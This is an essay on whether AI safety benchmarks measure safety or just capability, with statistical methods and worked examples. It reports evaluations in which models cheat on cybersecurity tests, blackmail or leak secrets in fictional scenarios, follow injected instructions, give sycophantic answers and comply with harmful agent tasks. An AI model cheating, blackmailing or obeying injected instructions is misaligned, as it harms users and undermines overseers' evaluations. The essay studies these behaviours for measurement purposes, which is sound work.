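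Noise in a benchmark's scores lowers their measured correlation with capability. If a benchmark's true scores correlate 0.80 with capability but half of the variance in its measured scores is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.80 × √0.5 = 0.57. If four fifths of the variance is noise, the correlation will be 0.36, and the benchmark will appear to measure something distinct from capability. The same can happen when nearly every model aces a benchmark, because the true scores then differ little and noise makes up more of the variance. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is good.

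They also mention the slope, meaning how many points the safety score gains for each unit of capability, and suggest that developers can exploit a benchmark for safetywashing when both correlation and slope are high. In the comments on the summary by adamk and colleagues, a reader called nostalgebraist objected that the two are not separate facts. For the Pearson coefficient,

slope = correlation × (spread of safety scores / spread of capability scores)

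so once the correlation is known, the slope adds only how widely the safety scores spread. The reader suggested reporting that spread directly, or else reporting the slope alone. One of the authors largely agreed, and explained what they had had in mind. Suppose two benchmarks both rank five models exactly by capability, but scores run from 90 to 94 on one and from 20 to 80 on the other. On the narrow benchmark, scaling up gains a developer four points at most, so a safety technique that adds five would stand out. On the wide one, the five points would be lost among the gains from scale.

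This reassurance doesn't apply to a composite index, where the correlation with capability matters more than the slope. Once the index maker normalises the scores, the range from 90 to 94 becomes as wide as the range from 20 to 80, and both benchmarks tilt the ranking towards more capable models by the same amount.

### How the choice of models changes the result

A benchmark's correlation with capability depends on which models are tested. Ren and colleagues write that their findings do not change markedly between base and chat models, which is true for many benchmarks, but their appendix contains large exceptions. On human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. On ambiguous BBQ questions, it was +0.31 among base models and −0.37 among chat models. A likely reason for the jailbreak result is that base models have not been trained to refuse,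 so whether one gives a harmful answer depends mostly on whether it is able to. Training chat models to refuse weakens the link between capability and harmful answers.

Whoever picks the models can therefore also influence the result. A reader of the summary pointed out that including more models with strong safety training would artificially lower the correlation. The authors accept that correlations for one set of models may not hold for later ones, and recommend recalculating them as training methods change.

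Correlations from small sets of models are especially unreliable. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe records of an agent's actions. Wang and colleagues found that the share of harmless records a model recognised as harmless correlated 0.85 with MMLU across their first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20 models. The negative correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks came from their original 21 models. The correlation was +0.54 in the next six models and +0.01 in a further 13.

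When a set includes related models, it provides less evidence than its size suggests. Eight of the 26 chat models in the Safetywashing study are Qwen-1.5 models of different sizes, and another five are Llama models from Meta. Models in a family share most of their training data and methods, so their results are not independent. All 26 models come from eight developers. If they provided only as much evidence as eight independent models, the interval around a correlation of 0.40 would run from −0.42 to 0.86.

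Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, handle this with a cluster bootstrap. They randomly sample whole model families with replacement, drawing as many as in the original set, and recalculate the correlation. Repeating this many times gives a spread of results, and thus an interval that reflects how few families there are. A simpler check is to leave out one developer at a time. When Wang and colleagues did this for R-Judge, the correlation between MMLU and balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model labels correctly) stayed between 0.66 and 0.82. The correlation between GPQA and recognising harmless records ranged from −0.24 to +0.21, so even its sign depended on which developers were included.

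A narrow range of capability weakens correlations too. Height helps greatly in basketball, but it predicts little about who is best within a professional league, where nearly everyone is tall. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation in a narrower group is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where u is the spread of capability in the narrow group divided by its spread in the full one. Take r = 0.79, the figure for MT-Bench, and a group of leading models with a third of the full spread. The correlation falls to 0.39, and a benchmark that was clearly on the high side of the line lands just below it, although nothing about the benchmark has changed.

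The Safetywashing study covers a wide range of models, from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of early 2024. It left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons, and in a separate calculation GPT-4o scored well above all the others. Correlations are likely to be weaker for an index that ranks only leading models, because they span a narrower range. The correlation should be calculated on the models the index ranks, but there will often be too few of them for a conclusive result, so it makes sense to calculate it on a wider set as well and report both.

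### Studies from 2026

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. They compared how closely benchmarks correlated within and across topics, instead of using a single capability score. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same topic. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The pattern held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. These results support the older study's main finding with about twice as many models, most of which that study had not covered.

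They also found that BBQ, a bias benchmark, clearly measures something other than bias. BBQ asks questions such as whether John or Maria is strong, when the text says only that they go to the gym together, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than it followed other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation was 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is one of the five scores in HELM Safety.

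A finding in the same paper complicates every capability correlation. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a grading method (by a language model or not) predicted similar rankings far better than sharing a topic did. A multiple-choice refusal test was grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-answer refusal tests. Many capability benchmarks are multiple choice, so a multiple-choice safety benchmark may correlate with them partly because of its format. Format probably explains some of why ETHICS and TruthfulQA differed from jailbreaks in the Safetywashing results, but it can't explain all of it, because MT-Bench has free answers graded by a model and still correlated 0.79 with capability. An index maker can reduce the problem by including capability benchmarks in more than one format.

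The results for agents are more mixed. In the study by Wang and colleagues, balanced accuracy on R-Judge, which tests whether models can judge safety, correlated 0.71 with MMLU, similar to the results for the knowledge tests of 2024. On whether agents act safely, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, notes preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own initiative. Capability is also harder to measure for agents. The exam scores that Wang and colleagues used correlated only 0.60 with success at simulated customer service in a shop, so adjusting for exam scores would not fully account for an agent's practical ability.

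### Eight models in the 2026 AI Safety Index

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute published totals from four safety benchmarks for eight companies' models. Meta's Muse Spark had no results. The benchmarks are HELM Safety, the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies, and TrustLLM covers six areas from truthfulness to privacy. The table lists these totals beside scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index.

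| Model | Capability | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Risk Index (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 150.7 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 149.8 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
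| Grok 4.3 | 148.9 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | assumed lowest | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

The capability rank of Mistral Large 3 is an assumption. It seems safe because the model is the oldest of the eight, but the results below also show what happens without this assumption.

The Risk Index has no ties, so the simple formula for rank correlation applies. From top to bottom, the models rank 2, 1, 6, 4, 5, 7, 3 and 8 for safety. The squared differences from their capability ranks are 1, 1, 9, 0, 0, 1, 16 and 0, which sum to 28, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 28 / (8 × 63) = 0.67. The other three have ties, so each tied model gets the average of the tied ranks, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks.

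| Safety total | Correlation with capability, eight models | 95% interval | Without Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.62 | −0.15 to 0.92 | 0.43 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.66 | −0.08 to 0.93 | 0.49 |
| TrustLLM | 0.68 | −0.06 to 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Risk Index | 0.67 | −0.07 to 0.93 | 0.50 |

All four correlations look fairly high, but their intervals are too wide to show how strong the relationships are. For AIR-Bench, r = 0.66 gives z = 0.79, with a margin of 1.96 / √5 = 0.88. The interval for z runs from −0.08 to 1.67, which converts to −0.08 to 0.93 for r. The data are therefore compatible both with no link and with a safety score that nearly duplicates the capability score. Excluding 0.40 from an interval around 0.66 would require at least 32 independent models.

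One weak model also accounts for much of the apparent link. Mistral Large 3 has the lowest capability score and comes last on every safety total, and including it raises each correlation by nearly 0.2. The other seven models span less than 10 points of capability. By comparison, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o is almost 20 points below the lowest of them. Because the seven cover such a narrow range, the link among models in general could easily be stronger than correlations near 0.5 suggest.

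The capability ranks are uncertain too. The capability scores of GLM-5.1, Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 are within two points of each other, but Epoch AI's interval for each is about nine or ten points wide. Across all 24 possible orders of these four models, the Risk Index's correlation with capability ranges from 0.52 to 0.83.

Another capability index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives an order similar to Epoch AI's at the top. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) puts GPT-5.5 at 60, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57, and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. Lower down, the index reverses Epoch AI's order for two models. According to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which republishes the scores, Grok 4.3 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 53.2 to 51.5 in June. Swapping only these two raises the Risk Index's correlation to 0.76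 and lowers AIR-Bench's to 0.63.

Two of the printed safety totals for Gemini 3.1 Pro are also suspect, and with only eight models, one wrong total can change a correlation substantially. Its AIR-Bench total is 0.77, but the four category scores printed beneath it range from 0.81 to 0.85. An average can't be lower than every score it includes, so the total may be a mistake. A total of 0.83 would raise the correlation for AIR-Bench from 0.66 to 0.78. The model's HELM Safety total of 0.87 matches the mean of four of its five scores, leaving out a zero on BBQ. Including the zero would lower the correlation for HELM Safety from 0.62 to 0.48.

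The institute says that the six tests in the Risk Index measure traits that "do not automatically improve with model size or training compute", and that their low correlation with capability helps prevent safetywashing. It cites Ren and colleagues, but their study included only one of the six tests, MACHIAVELLI, and found that its correlation with capability was negative and fairly strong.

The 2026 totals do not support the institute's claim that the Risk Index is independent of capability. The total score correlates with capability about as strongly as the three benchmarks for which the institute makes no such claim, and the correlation is above 0.40 with or without Mistral Large 3. However, the interval around this correlation is too wide to refute the claim for the total score.

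It does fail for one of the six tests. Agent Red Teaming, which measures how often attackers get an agent to misbehave, has results for seven of the eight models, and its correlation with capability is 0.96. Only 7 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven models would match the capability ranking that closely, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the six tests examined. The lowest correlation is −0.36, for TextQuests, which counts needlessly harmful acts in text adventure games. With eight models, that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

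The Agent Red Teaming result is the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found in 2024, when more capable chat models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. The tests differ, so the contrast doesn't prove a trend, but we would expect it if the developers of the strongest models have since put the most work into resisting attacks. It is also a good reason not to rely on capability correlations from two years earlier.

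## Comparing safety at equal capability

When a link between safety scores and capability is an error, an index maker can adjust for it in three ways. A partial correlation measures how much two safety scores still agree after removing what each shares with capability. A regression gives each model a residual, its actual safety score minus the score expected for its capability, and the index maker can rank models by these residuals. Matching limits comparisons to models of similar capability or from the same developer.

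### Partial correlation

Two safety benchmarks can rank models alike because both measure safety, or because both measure capability. Call the two safety scores X and Y and the capability score C, and write r(XY) for the correlation between X and Y. Then

partial correlation = (r(XY) − r(XC) × r(YC)) / √((1 − r(XC)²) × (1 − r(YC)²))

Suppose the safety scores correlate 0.60 with each other and 0.75 each with capability. The top line of the formula subtracts the agreement that capability alone would produce, which is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The bottom line rescales the remainder to the variance that capability leaves unexplained:

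(0.60 − 0.5625) / (1 − 0.5625) = 0.0375 / 0.4375 = 0.09

Capability accounts for almost all of the agreement between the two benchmarks, so that agreement does little to confirm either one. An average of the two would have a correlation of 0.84 with capability.

Controlling for capability can also reveal agreement between two safety scores. If one score correlates +0.5 with capability, the other correlates −0.5, and the two don't correlate with each other, their partial correlation is (0 + 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.33. The scores tend to agree at equal capability, but their opposite correlations with capability cancel this out in the raw correlation.

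### Why a poor capability measure leaves confounding behind

The formula assumes that C is capability itself, but an index maker only has test scores. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects the property and not noise. Noise multiplies the measure's correlations by the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.8, the correlation of 0.75 between each safety score and true capability shows up as 0.75 × √0.8 = 0.67. The correlation between the two safety scores is still 0.60, so the formula gives

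(0.60 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.27

An index maker could easily take 0.27 for a common safety trait, although two thirds of it is capability that the adjustment missed.

| Reliability of the capability measure | Measured correlation with each safety score | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

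A reliability of 0.8 is realistic for a capability score built from two benchmarks. The average of b benchmarks that correlate r with one another has a reliability of b × r / (1 + (b − 1) × r). The capability benchmarks in the Safetywashing study have an average correlation of 0.675, which gives a reliability of 0.81 for two benchmarks and 0.96 for the 12 that Ren and colleagues combined.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem using ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings. Both rise on hot days. In simulated figures for 120 days, their correlation was 0.49, and adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Adjusting instead for people's own ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, a spurious link remained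 after adjusting for heat ratings 92% of the time.

Testing more models doesn't solve this. Westfall and Yarkoni found that larger samples make false findings more likely, because the leftover confounding stays the same size while the margin of error shrinks. In the worked example, about 54 independent models would make the correlation of 0.27 statistically significant, while the true remaining correlation of 0.09 would require more than 500.

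They also found that false findings are most common when reliability is moderate. In *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) traced this to an assumption that the control and the other predictor are equally reliable. If only the control becomes more reliable, the spurious correlation falls steadily, so a better capability measure always helps, even if it is only moderately reliable. An index maker who knows the reliability can also undo the shrinkage before using the formula, in this case by dividing 0.67 by √0.8 to recover 0.75.

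A test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong kind of capability. In the data of Wang and colleagues, the two halves of MMLU rank models almost identically, which implies a reliability of 0.96 for the whole test. But their combined exam score correlated only 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. If practical skill inflates an agent's safety score, the exams have a reliability of roughly 0.60² = 0.36 as a measure of that skill. In the worked example, adjusting for exam scores would leave 0.50 of the original 0.60. The 0.36 is probably too low, since the customer-service scores are also noisy, but an index of agents still needs a capability measure that includes agent tasks.

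### Ranking models by residual

To rank models by residual, an index maker fits a straight line through their capability and safety scores and measures how far each model lies above or below it. Take five invented models and the share of harmful requests that each refuses. The best-fitting line is

expected refusals = 10 + capability score

| Model | Capability | Harmful requests refused | Expected | Residual | Rank by refusals | Rank by residual |
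|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 89% | 90% | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 70 | 84% | 80% | +4 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 60 | 71% | 70% | +1 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 50 | 50% | 60% | −10 | 5 | 5 |
| T | 40 | 56% | 50% | +6 | 4 | 1 |

Model T ranks first by residual although it complies with 44% of harmful requests, while Model P, which complies with 11%, ranks fourth. This is because T complies with fewer harmful requests than its capability predicts, and P with slightly more. If capable models refuse more only because they are more capable, the residuals may reflect their developers' safety work. But a business that chose T over P because of this ranking would get a less capable model that complies with four times as many harmful requests.

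A residual also depends on which other models are in the table. Without model S, the line becomes flatter, T's residual drops from 6 to 0.3, and Q takes first place, even though T itself hasn't changed. A model's raw refusal rate doesn't depend on the other models.

Researchers on dementia have used residuals in much the same way, to find people whose memory is better than the state of their brain would predict. Elman, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience*, advise against it because the residual remains too close to the original score. For a straight-line fit, the correlation between the two is

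√(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the score and the thing adjusted for. In their data on 839 people, memory correlated 0.56 with the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and the residual still correlated 0.83 with memory. A safety benchmark with a capability correlation of 0.40 would have a residual that correlates 0.92 with the raw score. Adjusting it would barely alter the ranking, and anything that the residual predicted, the raw score would probably predict too.

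When a safety score correlates more strongly with capability, the residual differs more from the raw score, but a larger share of the residual is noise. *Reliable Panel Regression* (2026), a paper on methods for data that follow the same units over time, points out that adjusting removes part of the signal but none of the random measurement error. If noise accounts for 20% of the variance in a safety score and capability for 56% (a correlation of 0.75), the residual keeps 44% of the variance, and nearly half of that is noise. An index maker who publishes residuals should therefore include an uncertainty interval with each one.

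### Matching on capability or developer

In matching, the evaluator pairs models whose capability scores are within a chosen tolerance of each other and compares their safety scores. This method does not assume a linear relationship between capability and safety, and readers can check it by looking at the pairs. A narrower tolerance makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer pairs.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are reasonably matched in capability, just over two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran both on its cybersecurity tests and counted how often they broke the rules to reach the goal. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in 11.4% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The difference of 2.3 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3.9, so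 it may be due to chance. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, tried to cheat in 14.1% and 12.6% of runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with capability across developers and concludes that training methods substantially shape cheating.

Matched models can differ much more in how well they resist attack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes some recent systems that could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks and others that took specialists many hours to break. AISI attributes the difference mostly to how much effort each company put into defences. It also found that GPQA scores explained only 9.7% of the variance in resistance to attacks. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, not far below the 0.40 that Ren and colleagues use as their threshold.

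Comparing models from the same developer controls for many factors that a capability score misses, such as training data, safety methods and company policy. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on applying human rights to people's lives, scores models separately on capability and on avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. On this benchmark, then, the more capable model in each pair was at best slightly safer.

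However, a result from one generation of models may not hold for the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash, scoring 1.94 against 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro was less sycophantic than Flash, scoring 1.46 against 1.53.

The strictest form of matching starts from the same model and changes only its training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares pairs of models trained with identical settings and the same random seed, where only the answers in the training data differ. One set of answers is meant to induce misalignment and the other is a control. The paper also flags any model whose capability score falls more than five percentage points below the original's after training. Loss of capability explained only a small part of the changes in misaligned behaviour. This design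 gives much better evidence about causes than a comparison of finished products, but it requires training the models, which makers of public rankings usually can't do.

### A test on agent benchmarks

The most thorough attempt so far to adjust agent safety benchmarks for capability is *Safety, or Just Capability?*, from July 2026. Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, using each benchmark's official code and scoring. They ran R-Judge, which contains 571 records of agents' actions; AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks; and InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. They also ran AgentDojo, but on only five models, too few to analyse.

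Each model answered the same 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions, and its capability score was the average of its two standardised scores. Testing the models directly avoided relying on scores that developers had obtained under different conditions.

They then picked three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks. The first was success at 40 simulated customer-service tasks. The second was how often a model avoided blackmailing people or leaking secrets in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The third was how safely it answered 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three known jailbreaks. A benchmark that measures something about safety beyond capability should predict the second or third outcome after adjustment, but there is no obvious reason for it to predict the first.

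To adjust for capability, they converted all scores to ranks, regressed each safety score and each outcome on the capability ranks, and correlated the residuals. The first row of the table shows plain correlations with capability, and the other rows show these partial correlations.

| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
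| R-Judge, share of harmless records recognised | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

More capable models tended to do better at ordinary customer-service tasks, but not at avoiding blackmail and leaks. Across the 20 models with both results, the two correlations differed by 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48. When Wang and colleagues left out each developer in turn, the difference stayed between 0.90 and 1.16. The negative correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks is less certain. It weakened to −0.16 on 40 models, and the intervals for both the original set (−0.85 to +0.09) and the larger one (−0.54 to +0.22) include zero. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the customer-service tasks on the new models, so nobody knows whether the contrast holds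 for them.

Only one capability-adjusted correlation is clearly different from zero, the +0.72 between AgentHarm and resisting jailbreaks. Its interval, from resampling whole developers, runs from 0.17 to 0.97. The adjustment probably mattered little here. Capability correlated only 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks, so there was almost no shared effect to remove.

The two tests also overlap. Both measure how far a model goes along with harmful requests, and both use OpenAI models as graders. Their agreement is good evidence that AgentHarm measures harmful compliance, but little evidence about safety in general. AgentHarm's partial correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result. Across every possible pair of scores for those models, the correlation between the two tests stays between 0.46 and 0.78, but if both models had scored 0.90 for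 safety, the interval would run from −0.22 to 0.90.

The other partial correlations are too uncertain to show that a link is absent. With 18 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.40. AgentHarm's partial correlation with task success is −0.23, with an interval from −0.79 to +0.23. Wang and colleagues warn against reading these results as proof that the benchmarks are independent of task success.

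The result also depends on the choice of metric. Across the 18 models that completed all three benchmarks, avoiding blackmail and leaks had a partial correlation of +0.41 with the share of harmless R-Judge records a model recognised, and −0.46 with the share of unsafe records it recognised. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but less careful researchers could have published either one as a finding.

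And because the exams don't test planning or the use of tools, any link that remains after adjustment may still come from those skills.

### Differences within and between developers

When Wang and colleagues matched by developer in the enlarged set, the correlations between exam scores and the two safety outcomes averaged near zero, but with large differences in both directions.

| Developer | Models | Correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks | Correlation with resisting jailbreaks |
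|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

There is too little data to conclude that scaling up makes models safer at Anthropic and OpenAI and more dangerous at Mistral. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a perfect −1.00 would turn up by chance once in 24 tries. Nearly all of Anthropic's models score close to the maximum, so its +0.71 rests on tiny differences.

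Models of similar capability from different developers can clearly behave differently, although the exact share of the difference that developers account for is uncertain. Among three models with nearly the same exam score, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Users rate both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet highly, but in *PropensityBench* Gemini had one of the strongest tendencies towards harmful actions, while Claude's was much weaker than that of most models with higher ratings.

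A larger study suggests the opposite, at least for open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. They used a regression to separate the effects of model family, size and release date. Among open-weight models, size and release date were the main determinants of safety.

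The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The open-weight models ranged from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters, and such large differences in size can easily outweigh differences between companies. Nakao and Takemoto also found a median violation rate of 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for proprietary ones. All the proprietary models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so this gap is partly a difference between developers. Later release dates may reflect better safety training as much as greater capability, because developers have learned more about safety training over time. Nakao and Takemoto also compared 14 models that others had fine-tuned for medicine with the general models they were built from, and found no significant overall gain in safety.

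### When adjustment goes too far

Adjusting for release date to remove the effect of capability would also remove some of the effect of safety work. Adjusting for capability itself also removes real differences in safety when capability makes a model actually safer. Epidemiologists call this overadjustment and have often assumed that it only makes an effect look smaller than it is.

*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting for a mediator can also exaggerate an effect or reverse it. In the paper's simulation, women with more education smoke less, which lowers their risk of breast cancer, while other consequences of education raise it. The total difference in risk is 2 percentage points. After adjusting for smoking, it appears to be 13 points, because the adjustment removes the one path that offsets the others.

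Adjusting an index of accidents for capability could easily reverse its result. Suppose a developer's new model causes 20 fewer accidents per 1,000 tasks than the old one because it is more capable, and 5 more because the company rushed its safety training. Users see 15 fewer accidents. An index that adjusts for capability removes the 20 and reports the new model as 5 accidents worse. That result fairly describes the safety training, but it is false as a description of the product, which causes fewer accidents than before.

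Adjustment also overcorrects when the capability measure partly reflects the safety that the index is meant to measure. PropensityBench, for example, takes its capability scores from users' votes. If users favor both capability and good behavior, then among equally popular models the less capable ones will tend to behave better. Adjusting for votes would create a negative correlation between capability and safety even if the two were unrelated. A similar problem arises when a model refuses biology exam questions as a precaution, because the refusals lower its capability score.

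An index maker also should not adjust safety benchmarks for one another to isolate what each one adds. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* explains the mistake using measures of social class. Adjusting each measure for the others removes what they all have in common, which may be the core of what they are meant to measure. If AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure harmful compliance, adjusting one for the other would remove most of that and keep what is peculiar to each test.

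*Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* warns that controls chosen without a causal reason can leave an estimate more biased than using no controls. Whether matching models by developer is justified depends on the question. Matching holds company policy constant, so it suits an index maker who wants to know how capability affects safety. It can't help rank the companies, because such a ranking is supposed to show the differences between their policies.

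## Checking whether the scoring rule rewards failure or blanket refusal

An indicator that doesn't correlate with capability may still be a poor measure of safety, because opposite effects of capability on the score can cancel out. To find out whether they do, an index maker has to look at how the test scores a model's behaviour.

Suppose a test gives agents harmful tasks and calculates

harm score = share of tasks attempted × average share of an attempted task completed

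Lower scores are better. Here are five invented models, from the least capable to the most.

| Model | Capability rank | Tasks attempted | Completed when attempted | Harm score | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5 | 80% | 15% | 0.12 | 2 |
| G | 4 | 70% | 30% | 0.21 | 5 |
| H | 3 | 40% | 35% | 0.14 | 3 |
| J | 2 | 25% | 40% | 0.10 | 1 |
| K | 1 | 20% | 90% | 0.18 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 20, so the capability correlation is 1 − (6 × 20) / (5 × 24) = 0. An index maker who checked only this figure would miss that capability affects both parts of the score. Without exception, the more capable a model is, the fewer tasks it attempts and the more of each it completes. Model F, the weakest, attempts four times as many harmful tasks as model K, the strongest, but still ranks above it because it fails at most of them.

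An index of propensity should rank K first and F last. The table's order fits an index of total risk better, though it would change if F became more competent or faced easier tasks.

### Failed attempts that count as safe

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) works much like the invented test. It contains 110 harmful tasks that each require several tools. In one, the agent has to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. Each task has a checklist that covers, for example, whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. The harm score is the average share of the checklist that the agent satisfies. An agent scores zero if it refuses at once, or if it tries the task but satisfies nothing on the checklist.

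The rule makes sense for its original purpose of comparing jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks get a model to cooperate but leave its answers too muddled to do any harm, and counting these as successes would exaggerate the danger. But when an index maker uses the same score to rank models, a model that is incompetent even without a jailbreak gets credit for safety.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also reported refusals and completion separately, which makes the effect visible. The table shows five of their 15 models, tested without a jailbreak. The last column covers harmless versions of the same tasks, such as emailing a consulate about a lost passport.

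| Model | Tasks refused | Completed when not refused | Harm score | Harmless versions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 62.7% | 62.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 77.5% | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75.5% | 29.3% | 7.4% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 91.0% | 13.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.9% | 40.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo refused almost nothing and GPT-4o mini refused more than a fifth of the tasks, yet their harm scores are practically equal. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its harm score is only about half as high. It also completed less than 40% of the harmless versions, so its poor results on the harmful ones probably reflect incompetence more than reluctance. (The Gemini results leave out about 16% of the tasks because of a technical fault.)

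Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on AgentHarm, is a more complicated case. In the original data it refused more tasks than any other model. Even if it had completed 90% of the 6.1% it did not refuse, its harm score would have been only about 5.5%, the second lowest of the 15. Incompetence therefore explains little of its good result in that data.

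Failure to complete tasks may explain more of the result in the later study, where the model's harm score was higher, at 0.11. If the model again completed about 41% of the tasks it attempted, it must have attempted about 27% of all the tasks. An equally willing model that completed 90% of its attempts would have had a harm score of 0.24. On the scale that Wang and colleagues use, where 1 is safest, it would have scored 0.76 rather than 0.89, level with the model in fifth place.

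The remedy is to report attempts and completion separately and use the one that fits the construct. The attempt rate fits propensity. The harm score is closer to total risk, preferably reported with the attempt rate, which indicates what a more competent version of the model might do. Wang and colleagues tried replacing the harm score with a refusal rate. The two correlated 0.69 across 19 models, so the choice would noticeably change a ranking. But it hardly affected their main finding, as the capability-adjusted correlation with resisting jailbreaks went from 0.72 to 0.67.

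Refusing and failing can be hard to tell apart. GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the tasks and completed 90.1% of the others, which should give a harm score of 0.511 × 0.901 = 0.46. Its actual score was 0.484, presumably because it sometimes carried out a few steps before refusing. It also resisted in ways that a refusal count can easily miss, such as writing a tweet that discouraged self-harm when the task was to encourage it. The harmless versions help here too, because a model that seldom refuses but completes far fewer harmful tasks than harmless ones is probably resisting without openly refusing.

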